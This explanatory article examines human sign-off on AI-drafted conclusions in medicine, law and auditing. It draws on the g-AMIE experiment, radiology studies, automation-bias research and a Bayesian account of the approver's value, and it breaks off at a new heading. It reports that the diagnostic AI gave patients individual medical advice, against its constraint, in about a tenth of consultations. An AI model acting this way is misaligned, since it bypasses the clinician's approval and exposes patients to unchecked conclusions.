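# Human approval of AI-drafted conclusions in high-stakes professional work

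## What it means for a human to approve an AI's conclusion

Under human approval, an AI system drafts a conclusion, such as a diagnosis, an audit finding, a legal argument or a recommendation, and the draft has no effect until a licensed person approves it. This approver can accept, change or reject the draft. Doctors, lawyers and auditors have long signed work that juniors drafted. More recently, language models (software that generates text) have begun to write the drafts, and sometimes also to collect the facts behind them.

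At a hypothetical clinic, patients with abdominal pain first describe their symptoms to an AI by text. The AI asks when the pain began, where it is, and whether they have had a fever or vomiting. It then drafts a clinical note, the conclusion "gastroenteritis, treat at home", and a message giving the patient that conclusion. A doctor who has never met the patient reads all this on a screen. The doctor can edit the draft, call the patient in, or accept the draft, in which case the message goes out and the patient stays home.

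The clinic is imaginary, but Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues built a system of this kind at Google, called g-AMIE, which they describe in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). They modelled it on the way experienced physicians oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and tested it on 60 scenarios with actors playing the patients.

### From evidence to later scrutiny

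The doctor is absent from the first step, when the AI, g-AMIE, gathers evidence by questioning the patient. It takes a general history, lists candidate diagnoses, asks further questions to tell them apart, and reads a summary back to the patient for correction. It moves towards closing the conversation when its confidence in a diagnosis is high or when it reaches a limit on turns. Its choice of questions affects every later step, because a doctor cannot review an answer to a question that nobody asked. Examiners had listed ten "red flag" symptoms for each scenario. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, more than the 40% and 51.7% covered by two groups of human clinicians doing the same text intake, but it still left about a third out of the record.

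The AI also writes the first draft. In g-AMIE this is a standard four-part note: what the patient reports, what someone has measured or observed, the assessment, and the plan. The second part can stay empty because nobody is in the room to physically examine the patient.

The doctor reviews the draft within limits that other people set. The designers put the transcript on the left of the screen, the note in the middle and the proposed message on the right. The clinic decides how many drafts the doctor reviews in an hour. Only the doctor decides whether to sign off the message, with or without edits, or ask for a follow-up consultation. Approval authority is the recognised right to make that choice, and an override is a decision to reject the draft or materially change it.

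Then the conclusion takes effect, and control passes to the patient, who follows the advice or doesn't. Keeping a draft from taking effect early turns out to be hard. A worried patient will ask the AI outright what is wrong, and a system trained to be helpful may oblige. Vedadi and colleagues therefore added a second AI component that screened each reply for individual medical advice and rewrote it where necessary. Even so, g-AMIE kept entirely clear of such advice in only 90% of consultations. In the other tenth, some of the conclusion reached the patient before any doctor had seen it. (Early-career physicians working under the same ban managed 71.7%, so the difficulty is not peculiar to machines.)

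The last step, which may never happen, is later scrutiny through a complaint, a hospital's incident review, a licensing board or a court. Neither the AI nor the approver controls this step, but both have already influenced it, because investigators work from the transcript, the draft, the edits and the signature.

The doctor thus controls one decisive step in a process that others mostly run. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) defines authority as permission to turn a recommendation into a consequential decision. It adds that whoever selects the evidence and the alternatives can shape the decision without having any right to approve it. Economists draw a similar distinction between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control over what is decided). For approval to be substantive, the paper argues, the approver must actually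 be able to inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming ceremonial. The paper is about scientific research and does not test its framework in practice, but the criteria also apply to the clinic. A doctor who can see the transcript and call the patient back formally meets them, but probably does not meet them in practice with only forty seconds per draft.

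### Why a named person signs

Other professions have older forms of the same checkpoint. A lawyer signs a brief that an associate may have written. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (Counsel Stack, *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*) requires an attorney of record to sign every pleading and written motion, and the court strikes an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. A radiologist signs the report on a scan. The American College of Radiology (ACR) calls for a final report by the interpreting physician after every examination, and it excludes even preliminary interpretation from the role of nurses and technologists. In the UK, an audit partner signs the firm's opinion on a company's accounts. *Companies Act 2006, Section 503* (2006) introduced the requirement that this person, the senior statutory auditor, sign in their own name on the firm's behalf.

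In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court gave one reason to insist on a person even when a firm or hospital with more money stands behind the work. A lawyer had signed papers alleging forgery without adequate investigation, and a lower court had imposed a $100,000 sanction on the lawyer's firm. The justices ruled that, under the wording of Rule 11 at the time, only the individual signer could be sanctioned. A lawyer who signs a paper vouches for its contents and also that "he personally has applied his own judgment", which a trusted subordinate cannot do for him. The majority also thought that lawyers take more care when they know they will be penalized themselves, rather than their partnership.

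Justice Marshall, dissenting, saw a more practical purpose, which was to give the court one identifiable person who could answer questions about a filing months or years later. He accepted individual accountability but saw no reason to spare the firm. The rule-makers later adopted his view on the firm's liability, and under the present rule courts normally hold the firm jointly responsible.

The audit rule separates these purposes. Under *Companies Act 2006, Section 504* (2006), signing the report adds nothing to the senior auditor's civil liability, so Parliament must have wanted a name on the opinion for some reason other than adding a person to sue. Licensing gives a further reason to require a person's approval in all these fields, because a regulator can examine people before admitting them to practice and remove them afterwards, but has no comparable power over a draft.

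Human approval works only if the person approving actually judges the conclusion. Richmond (2025) complains that lawyers too often treat signing a court paper as a rote task, when they should at least pause to reassure themselves that it is valid. The complaint concerns ordinary legal practice, with or without AI. A signature is therefore sometimes poor evidence that someone checked the document.

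### Approval, monitoring and review afterwards

People use "human oversight" for several arrangements that differ in what happens when the human does nothing. Under approval, the draft stays in the queue. Under monitoring, the system carries on unless someone stops it. Under appeal or retrospective review, the conclusion has already taken effect and the human can only correct it. If a clinic let the AI's message go out automatically when the doctor hadn't replied within an hour, it would have switched from approval to monitoring, even if the doctor's screen looked the same.

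A trial of a related system in real care had two layers of human oversight, neither of which consisted of approving a draft. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician monitored each chat live over a shared screen and was to interrupt if there was an immediate concern about harm to anyone, if the AI caused the patient significant distress, if the conversation threatened clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No chat met these criteria. AMIE presented possible diagnoses to patients during the chat, in tentative wording, and nobody had to approve them first. A different clinician then saw each patient, with the transcript and a summary available, and reached a diagnosis in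 the usual way.

In October 2026 Nolla Health announced a state-authorised pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne, and physicians move in stages from approving prescriptions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it reaches them. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving an escalation or a side effect. To move to each new stage, the pilot must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and obtain the state's written consent.

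Only the first stage is approval in the sense used here. The later stages may be sensible for acne, which the company describes as well understood and low risk, since a weekly review would catch a badly chosen skin cream in time to change it. They are less suited to abdominal pain, because a weekly review would not catch a missed appendicitis until after the appendix had burst.

Another weakness of appeals is that the affected person has to start them. A borrower knows that the bank refused the loan, but a patient told "gastroenteritis, treat at home" has no particular reason to suspect an error until the pain gets worse.

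### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose a patient types that the pain started near the navel and moved to the lower right, a classic sign of appendicitis, but the AI's note reads "diffuse cramps". The doctor reads and approves the note without checking the transcript, and the patient's appendix ruptures at home. Who is responsible?

Approving an AI's conclusion has no single meaning, because it can involve several kinds of responsibility. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish these in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

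Porter and colleagues count something as a cause of an outcome if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for that outcome. By this test, the AI's draft and the doctor's approval are both causes, since the message needed both. An outcome can have many causes, and they need not be people.

**Holding a role.** The doctor had the task of checking the draft. The clinic also had duties, such as giving the doctor enough time to check it. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be achievable with the support available, so a clinic that sets an impossible quota has assigned the role badly. They also hold that an AI system can have tasks, but that it has no legal duties because no legal system treats it as a person, and no moral duties because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

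To deserve blame for a bad outcome, a person must have helped cause it, had a practical choice, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or standard of care. A doctor who had time to open the transcript but didn't bother seems blameworthy. If the clinic allowed only forty seconds per draft, much of the blame shifts to whoever set that pace. If the patient described the pain wrongly, perhaps nobody is to blame.

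**Answerability** is the duty and the ability to explain a conclusion to those entitled to ask. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which covers to whom someone is responsible as well as for what. The doctor owes this patient an explanation even if the doctor did nothing wrong, but may not be able to give a full one. The doctor can explain the decision to accept the draft, but may have no idea why the AI turned a moving pain into diffuse cramps.

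**Owing compensation.** Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear another legal sanction. In negligence, the most common route to liability in common-law countries, the patient must show a duty of care, a breach, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. The party that pays may not be the one that erred, since an employer can be vicariously responsible for an employee's wrong without having helped cause it (*What's my role?*, 2024). Contracts and regulators can also assign liability. Utah's terms for the acne pilot forbid the company to disclaim liability to users for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

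In the appendicitis case, the AI and the doctor both helped cause the outcome. The doctor's job was to check the AI's conclusion, and the doctor owes the patient an explanation, but a manager may deserve most of the blame, and the hospital or its insurer may pay the compensation.

### Assistant, arbiter, manager

Workplaces already separate the power to make a decision from the duty to explain it. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 US workers about the AI systems they used every day. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in what the paper calls management, which ranged from a recruiting director to restaurant crew. For each system, the researchers asked who made the consequential decision and who had to justify it or bear the consequences. They found three positions.

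In healthcare the AI was an *assistant* that flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses, and clinicians made the decision and were accountable for it. Automated underwriting software in finance was an *arbiter* that approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to tell customers the outcome. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. Staff often could not say which factors had led to a refusal, and they had few ways to record special circumstances, such as a bankruptcy after a natural disaster.

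In the *manager* position, the AI's output was the expected course of action, whether it was a restaurant shift plan or a hiring recommendation, and following it needed no explanation. The recruiting director could still depart from it, but "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Lee and colleagues used this need for justification to distinguish the manager from the assistant, whose output professionals evaluate and override as a normal part of their practice.

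Approval clearly stays with the human only when the AI is in the assistant position. An AI in the arbiter position openly takes approval away, while one in the manager position may leave the human the right to say no but make it hard to use. Lee and colleagues call the result "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain accountable for outcomes when authority over those outcomes has shifted partly or wholly to the AI.

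Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each position is, and the researchers do not claim that the list is complete. Each position also came almost entirely from one line of work, so the study cannot show whether clinicians kept their authority because of how the AI was set up or because they were clinicians. The healthcare systems in the sample mostly raised flags and made suggestions. An AI that interviews the patient and produces a finished note and message does much more, whether one regards it as an elaborate tool or as something closer to a junior colleague.

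The AI in the abdominal-pain clinic is designed to be an assistant. But if the clinic required doctors to justify in writing every draft they rejected, and none they accepted, the AI would soon occupy the manager position, even with the same software and the same doctor's name under every message.

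## What professionals do when they review an AI's draft

In the g-AMIE experiment, which Google published in July 2025, doctors did almost exactly the same job as the doctor in the abdominal-pain clinic. The researchers knew the right answer in every case, so they could measure whether the review improved the conclusions.

### Sixty cases and three kinds of drafter

An actor played each patient three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. None of the drafters was allowed to give advice, and all of them then wrote the same kind of note and proposed message. Vedadi and colleagues built half of the 60 scenarios around conditions that UK guidance expects a physician assistant to handle alone, and half around conditions that it does not. They favoured harder cases so that the overseers would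 have something to correct.

Twenty more experienced physicians, who had all supervised colleagues before, acted as the overseers. They did not know who or what had written each draft, and the researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. A separate panel of 19 physicians, who could see the correct diagnosis, rated the drafts before and after the overseers' edits.

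The overseers sent 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, some of them after editing, and asked for a follow-up consultation in the other cases. They sent the same share of the messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% of those from the early-career physicians. g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, against 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. (An AI model did this scoring, but the panel also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses highest.)

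The nurse practitioners and physician assistants got the first-choice diagnosis wrong twice as often as g-AMIE, yet the overseers sent just as many of their messages. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that the approved drafts were right, although an overseer can correct a diagnosis before sending the message, and a message can be sound even if the leading diagnosis is wrong, for example because it refers the patient for the right test. The panel thought the overseer's decision was appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In most of the others, it thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately.

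Physicians who reviewed a g-AMIE case without speaking to the patient spent about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer to review than human-written ones because they were long. In *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) add that the overseers found the work mentally demanding. They also warn against reading the results as a ranking of AI and clinicians, because the clinicians had not been trained in the workflow, which suits an AI better than a person.

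### What the edits changed

The overseers saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they reviewed across all the drafters, most often the plan. They added tests and advice about when to seek more urgent care. They also shortened g-AMIE's notes, often by deleting its reasons for preferring one diagnosis to another.

The panel judged that these edits improved the AI's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios (6.7%), made them worse in 13 (21.7%) and made no difference in 43. Edits to the human drafts improved the diagnoses more often, in 20% of scenarios for the early-career physicians and 16.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

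Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the difference could be partly statistical, because a draft that is already good has more room to get worse than to get better. They also think overseers and panel members may have pictured different settings. For instance, an overseer who shortens a list of alternatives to spare the next reader could get a lower score from someone judging the list on completeness.

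A more basic explanation is that the overseers had no information beyond what g-AMIE had. They saw only the transcript and the note, so they couldn't press on an abdomen or notice that someone looked grey. They could ask for a follow-up consultation, but in interviews they complained that the system gave them too few ways to contact the patient or escalate the case. The experiment tested a second opinion on the same text, and its results do not carry over to a doctor who has met the patient. In the Boston trial with 100 real patients, the treating doctors could read the medical records and examine the patient, while AMIE could do neither. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reports that blinded evaluators rated the two sets of diagnoses about equally but found the doctors' plans more practical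 and more cost-effective.

The overseers were better at catching mistakes in the record. g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered statements at a rate of 12.5%, which was no worse than the human drafters' 14.3% and 21%. In one case the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then treated gallbladder inflammation as less likely for that reason. The researchers read the edits and found that the overseers consistently corrected errors of this kind. The transcript was on the same screen, so an attentive reader could find the discrepancy without more information about the patient. A doctor who opened the transcript would have a good chance of catching "diffuse cramps" in the appendicitis case too.

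Newer models have overtaken Gemini 2.0 Flash, the drafting model, so the accuracy figures are out of date, probably more so than the findings about the overseers. A stronger model would leave fewer errors to find, so a careless edit would be more likely to alter a correct draft.

### Radiologists and the draft report

A radiologist who reviews an AI's draft can check it against the X-ray itself. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) examines such drafts in everyday use at Northwestern, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. Within seconds of a scan, a draft appeared in the radiologists' existing reporting software, and they could start from it or ignore it. The researchers compared 11,980 reports that began as AI drafts with an equal number that the same radiologists had written just before they started using the tool.

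Radiologists using the tool cut their average time per report by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, while those without it did not speed up over the same period. Colleagues rated 800 reports without knowing which had begun as AI drafts and found no difference in clinical accuracy. The number of reports later corrected barely changed, from 16 to 17, but this is a weak test because errors that nobody notices don't get corrected.

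The radiologists also rewrote much of the AI's text, making changes equivalent to 31 words per 100 for a typical chest film and 63 per 100 for other parts of the body. In a parallel test on 97,651 films, radiologists reported 33 unexpected collapsed lungs serious enough to call the clinical team about, and the AI had missed nine of them. The modest time savings, heavy rewriting and stable quality together suggest that these radiologists were checking the drafts. However, the study was not randomized, and they may have picked the drafts that looked most useful.

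*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at three Chinese hospitals in which two junior radiologists reported on each of 296 patients, one starting from an AI draft and the other from scratch. The drafts cut the average reporting time from 147.6 to 120.6 seconds and raised the quality score from 4.12 to 4.36. The juniors also improved the drafts. At least three experts on a panel preferred the AI's unedited report to the unaided junior's in 30.4% of cases, and they preferred the draft edited by a junior in 54.3%. This contrasts with g-AMIE, where the reviewers had only the transcript. A senior radiologist revised and finalized every report, so the juniors were not the final approvers.

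The largest time savings come from a study at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported on 1,054 chest films without AI and then, after a four-week break, reported on the same films with it. The software marked each suspected finding on the image and gave its probability. The radiologist accepted or rejected each finding, and the software put the accepted ones into a report. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For films that the AI classed as normal, it fell to 12 seconds.

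The 12-second figure covers the time from opening the film to finalizing the report, including dictation and typing. Software that fills in a normal report at a click would shorten this time even if the radiologist looked at the film for just as long. The radiologists had also seen the films once already, and two different computer systems recorded the times. In 12 seconds, a radiologist could have confirmed that a film was plainly normal, or could have been busy and accepted the draft without checking it properly. Sridharan and colleagues measured speed and did not assess whether the AI-assisted reports were accurate.

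The radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings from 46.7% of films, which is indirect evidence that they were checking its findings rather than simply accepting them. But they added a finding the AI had missed in only 3.1% of films. The software required them to decide on every finding it had marked, but did not require them to search for others. The AI may have missed very little, but without an independent reading of the films, there is no way to know whether the radiologists caught most of its omissions or only a small share. They were fastest on films with no AI marks, where they had nothing to reject.

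In a small test reported in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), one radiologist compared 100 AI-written reports with their X-rays, spending a median of 24.5 seconds on each, and found clinically significant errors in eight. Two weeks later, the same radiologist checked the reports again, this time with the AI's step-by-step reasoning alongside. The median rose to 42.5 seconds, and the radiologist found clinically significant errors in the same eight reports and in three more that had passed the first, quicker check. The reasoning, the extra time or the second look may have helped, but a test with one reader and a fixed order can't separate their effects.

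These figures can't be safely applied to other hospitals. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies of AI-written medical reports and judged none to be at low risk of bias. The effects on workload were mixed. In one study of brain scans, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but editing took longer when the AI drafted the report's conclusions.

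### Errors planted in replies to patients

Missed errors are hard to count in studies of everyday practice because nobody knows in advance which drafts are wrong. Biro and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by running a simulation with known errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.

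The fourth resembles the draft in the abdominal-pain clinic. A child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acid builds up in the blood, but the AI's draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem.

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four. On average, they missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to a summary of the same study in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

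If at least 65% missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft untouched, then at least a fifth of the physicians changed something in the faulty draft but left the error in. They may have softened the tone or fixed a sentence. A clinic that treated edits as proof of review would have counted these drafts as properly reviewed. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed that the drafts were safe to use.

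The study has limits beyond its size. The patients were fictitious, so nobody could be harmed and the physicians had no history with them. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how many would have made the same mistakes writing from scratch. A physician who let the outdated vaccination advice through may not have known it had changed.

Doctors seem to treat such drafts differently when they can ignore them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, doctors used few of the AI's drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts lightened their work. Doctors in the pilots may have thrown out the worst drafts, which the physicians in the simulation could not do, but low use doesn't show that they caught the errors in the drafts they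 kept.

### Automation bias and undue rejection

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. Agreeing with a machine's error does not prove automation bias, since the person might have made the same mistake alone.

In one of the best-known experiments, recounted in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of films correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but more than half of their ratings were still wrong when the suggestion was.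 These figures compare films with right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how the radiologists would have rated the same films with no suggestion.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only seven of 30 when they saw the AI's false mark. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. The AI clearly caused the change among the inexperienced readers, but the study had too few readers to safely conclude that experience gives full protection.

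The same willingness to follow an AI helps when the AI is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while wrong advice made decisions less accurate than without AI. Telling approvers to distrust the AI may therefore only replace errors from accepting wrong advice with errors from rejecting correct advice.

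The opposite error is undue rejection, in which an approver overrides a correct draft. The same group of people can make both errors. In breast screening, a second reader often checks the first reader's opinion, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI and human first readers. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given that opinion. But the second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI reading first (80.8%) than with a human reading first (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had set.

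People can also lose the benefit of a good AI without openly rejecting its answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group. The physicians may never have obtained the answers that the model gave when the researchers questioned it themselves, so the result may not mean that they wrongly rejected good answers.

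These cases can look the same in an approval log. Suppose that 10 of every 100 drafts at the clinic are wrong. A perfect doctor overrides those 10 and approves the other 90. A doctor who overrides 10 drafts at random also approves 90, but on average stops only one wrong draft and rejects nine that were right. Telling the two doctors apart requires the correct answers and a mixture of good and bad drafts. Showing that the AI *caused* a mistake also requires evidence of what the doctor would have concluded without the draft. The aneurysm study meets all three conditions. The g-AMIE experiment meets the first two, so its results show how many drafts review improved and how many it damaged, but not what the overseers would have diagnosed from the transcript alone.

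In some trials in real care, researchers check the doctors' notes for signs of automation bias. In one, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, they tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's help from those of doctors who had not. It did little better than chance, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the results would look much the same if they had barely read them.

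Review improves the conclusions overall only if it fixes more drafts than it spoils. If a share *p* of drafts is wrong, and the approver fixes a share *c* of those but spoils a share *r* of the correct ones, this means *c* × *p* > *r* × (1 − *p*). g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was wrong in 18.3% of scenarios. At that rate, an approver has to be more than about four and a half times as likely to fix a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. If a better model were wrong only 5% of the time, the approver would have to be more than 19 times as likely.

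This sum counts every error equally, but a clinic should not. Calling in a patient who only has gastroenteritis wastes an appointment, while sending home a patient who has appendicitis can lead to a ruptured appendix. A doctor who overrides several correct drafts for every dangerous one she catches may lower the clinic's accuracy and still be well worth having.

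## What the approver's own information is worth

An approver who can examine the patient may know things that the AI could not learn from a text chat. The value of that knowledge depends on how often it changes a decision and how much loss each change prevents.

Suppose the AI has drafted "gastroenteritis, treat at home" for 100 patients, and 10 of them actually have appendicitis. A missed appendicitis counts as 5 points of harm, and a needless override, which calls in a patient who could have stayed at home, counts as 1. These numbers are invented, and a real clinic might well rate a miss higher. A doctor who approves all 100 drafts misses 10 cases, which adds up to 50 points. Overriding all 100 would add up to 90, so a doctor who knows nothing more about these patients should approve every draft.

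If the doctor examines each patient before deciding, the examination catches 8 of the 10 cases and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90 patients. The two misses and nine needless overrides give a total loss of 10 + 9 = 19, compared with 50 without the examination, so the doctor's information is worth 50 − 19 = 31.

The benefit comes entirely from overriding the right drafts. A doctor who overrode 17 drafts at random would, on average, catch 1.7 cases, miss 8.3 and call in 15.3 patients unnecessarily. The total loss would be 41.5 + 15.3 = 56.8, which is worse than approving everything. Counting correct decisions would hide the benefit, because approving everything gives the right decision for 90 patients and the examining doctor is right for only 89.

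### Defining the approver's value

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a signal as the amount by which the best possible use of it reduces expected loss. The paper treats AI as an aid to a human decision-maker, so it measures what the AI adds to what the human already knows: v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H), where A is the AI's information, H is the human's, and v(A,H) is the value of having both.

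An approver joins the process after the AI, so the question is the reverse one, and the formula becomes

v(H|A) = v(A,H) − v(A).

This is the approver's marginal value. In the example it is 31 per 100 drafts, because the AI has already done its sorting when it writes "treat at home", and the 50 is the loss that remains after that sorting.

Using the information "as well as possible" means overriding a draft whenever the expected harm from a miss exceeds the expected harm from a needless override. With a miss weighted 5 and a needless override weighted 1, the doctor should override when the chance of appendicitis is above one in six. Before the examination the chance is 10%, so the doctor should approve the draft. After the examination it is 47% (8 in 17) for the 17 flagged patients and about 2% for the other 83, so the doctor should override the drafts for the flagged patients and approve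 the rest. If the two errors were weighted equally, the threshold would rise to one in two, and the examination would be worth nothing because even the flagged patients would fall below it.

The definition leaves out the doctor's time. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) includes it as a fixed penalty each time a case goes to a radiologist. With this penalty, examining all 100 patients is worthwhile only if the penalty per examination is below 0.31, about a third of the penalty for a needless override.

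The result also depends on what counts as the AI's information. If A means everything in the transcript, used perfectly, then a doctor who only rereads the transcript adds nothing. If A means the draft the AI wrote, the same doctor can add a good deal, for example by noticing that the AI wrongly wrote "diffuse cramps" for a pain that moved to the lower right. The overseers in the g-AMIE experiment could add value only in this way. A more careful AI would make these corrections unnecessary, but it would still lack the information a doctor gets by pressing on the patient's abdomen.

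### Evidence that both sides already have

A doctor's accuracy working alone is a poor guide to v(H|A), because the doctor's and the AI's signals could each be nearly worthless alone but very valuable together. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and they rely on different evidence. If only one is consulted and raises a flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both raise a flag, it is 83.1%.

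When the AI and the approver rely on the same evidence, one can add little to the other. An AI summary of an X-ray may help a layperson a great deal but add almost nothing for a radiologist who has already read the X-ray. Likewise, a second reading by an expert may add little if the AI has already extracted everything useful from the image.

Amin and colleagues describe the cases in between by imagining a large pool of separate clues about the truth, some of which the human has and some the AI has. Their overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. It ranges from zero, when everything in the AI's recommendation is new to the human, to one, when nothing in it is new.

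People who don't notice the overlap between their own information and the AI's may count the same evidence twice, an error called *correlation neglect*. Suppose a patient has no fever, which halves the odds of appendicitis, and the AI has already included this in its 10% estimate. The doctor then finds tenderness that multiplies the odds by 2.5. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2.5 to 9, a chance of about 22%, so the doctor should call the patient in. But if the doctor treats the absence of fever as new evidence and halves the odds again, the chance appears to be 12%, and the doctor approves the draft.

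Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error and similar measures of loss, the actual benefit of AI help equals v(A|H) minus a penalty for misusing the AI's signal. If the penalty is larger than v(A|H), the person would have done better without the AI. Similarly, the approver's actual contribution is v(H|A) minus whatever the approver loses by combining the two sources badly. A doctor who examined all 100 patients and then overrode 17 drafts at random would have information worth 31, but would leave the clinic 6.8 worse off than if the doctor had approved every draft.

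The researchers then work out who should decide when the human always neglects correlation. The table gives the results for the case they plot, in which the human's own evidence is as precise as general background knowledge. A signal's precision is the inverse of the variance of its error, so a more precise signal is more reliable.

| Share of the AI's evidence the human already has | Human alone is best | Human with AI is best | AI alone is best |
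|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | until the AI is 1.55 times as precise as the human | beyond that |
| 67% | while the AI is less than 0.68 times as precise | from 0.68 to 1.10 times | beyond that |
| 85% | until the AI is as precise as the human | never | beyond that |

A weak AI does harm when overlap exceeds one half, because it brings little new evidence and encourages double counting. With very high overlap, the human and the AI together are never the best option. In every row, the AI alone eventually does best, but only because the person keeps misusing its signal. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would always add something, at least if their time were free. In the model, therefore, approvers become useless as AI improves if they never learn which parts of a draft they already knew, but this outcome isn't inevitable.

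### Does the overlap grow as AI improves?

Amin and colleagues argue that the coefficient of overlap between the AI and the doctor stays roughly constant as the AI gets stronger, as long as it draws on the same kinds of sources. If each new generation picks up more clues from the same pool, more or less at random, the share of its clues that the doctor also has stays fixed. The overlap changes when the pool grows, for instance through a new sensor, or when people change which evidence they look at.

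However, the information that only the approver has can shrink even when the overlap stays constant, because the coefficient is a share of the AI's evidence, not the doctor's. For example, there might be 100 clues about a patient's abdomen, of which 80 can come out in a text chat and 20 require an examination. The doctor has all 20 examination clues and 20 of the others. An AI that uses 40 of the text clues will share about 10 of them with the doctor, an overlap of 25%. An improved AI that uses all 80 will share 20, which is also 25%, but the number of clues that only the doctor has falls from 30 to 20. That number can't fall further unless the AI gets some of the examination clues another way, such as by the clinic having patients record their temperature or film themselves trying to stand up straight.

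In the long run, the approver's contribution therefore depends mostly on evidence the AI cannot get. A doctor who knows only what the patient typed, for example, has no such evidence.

### When human and AI make the same mistakes

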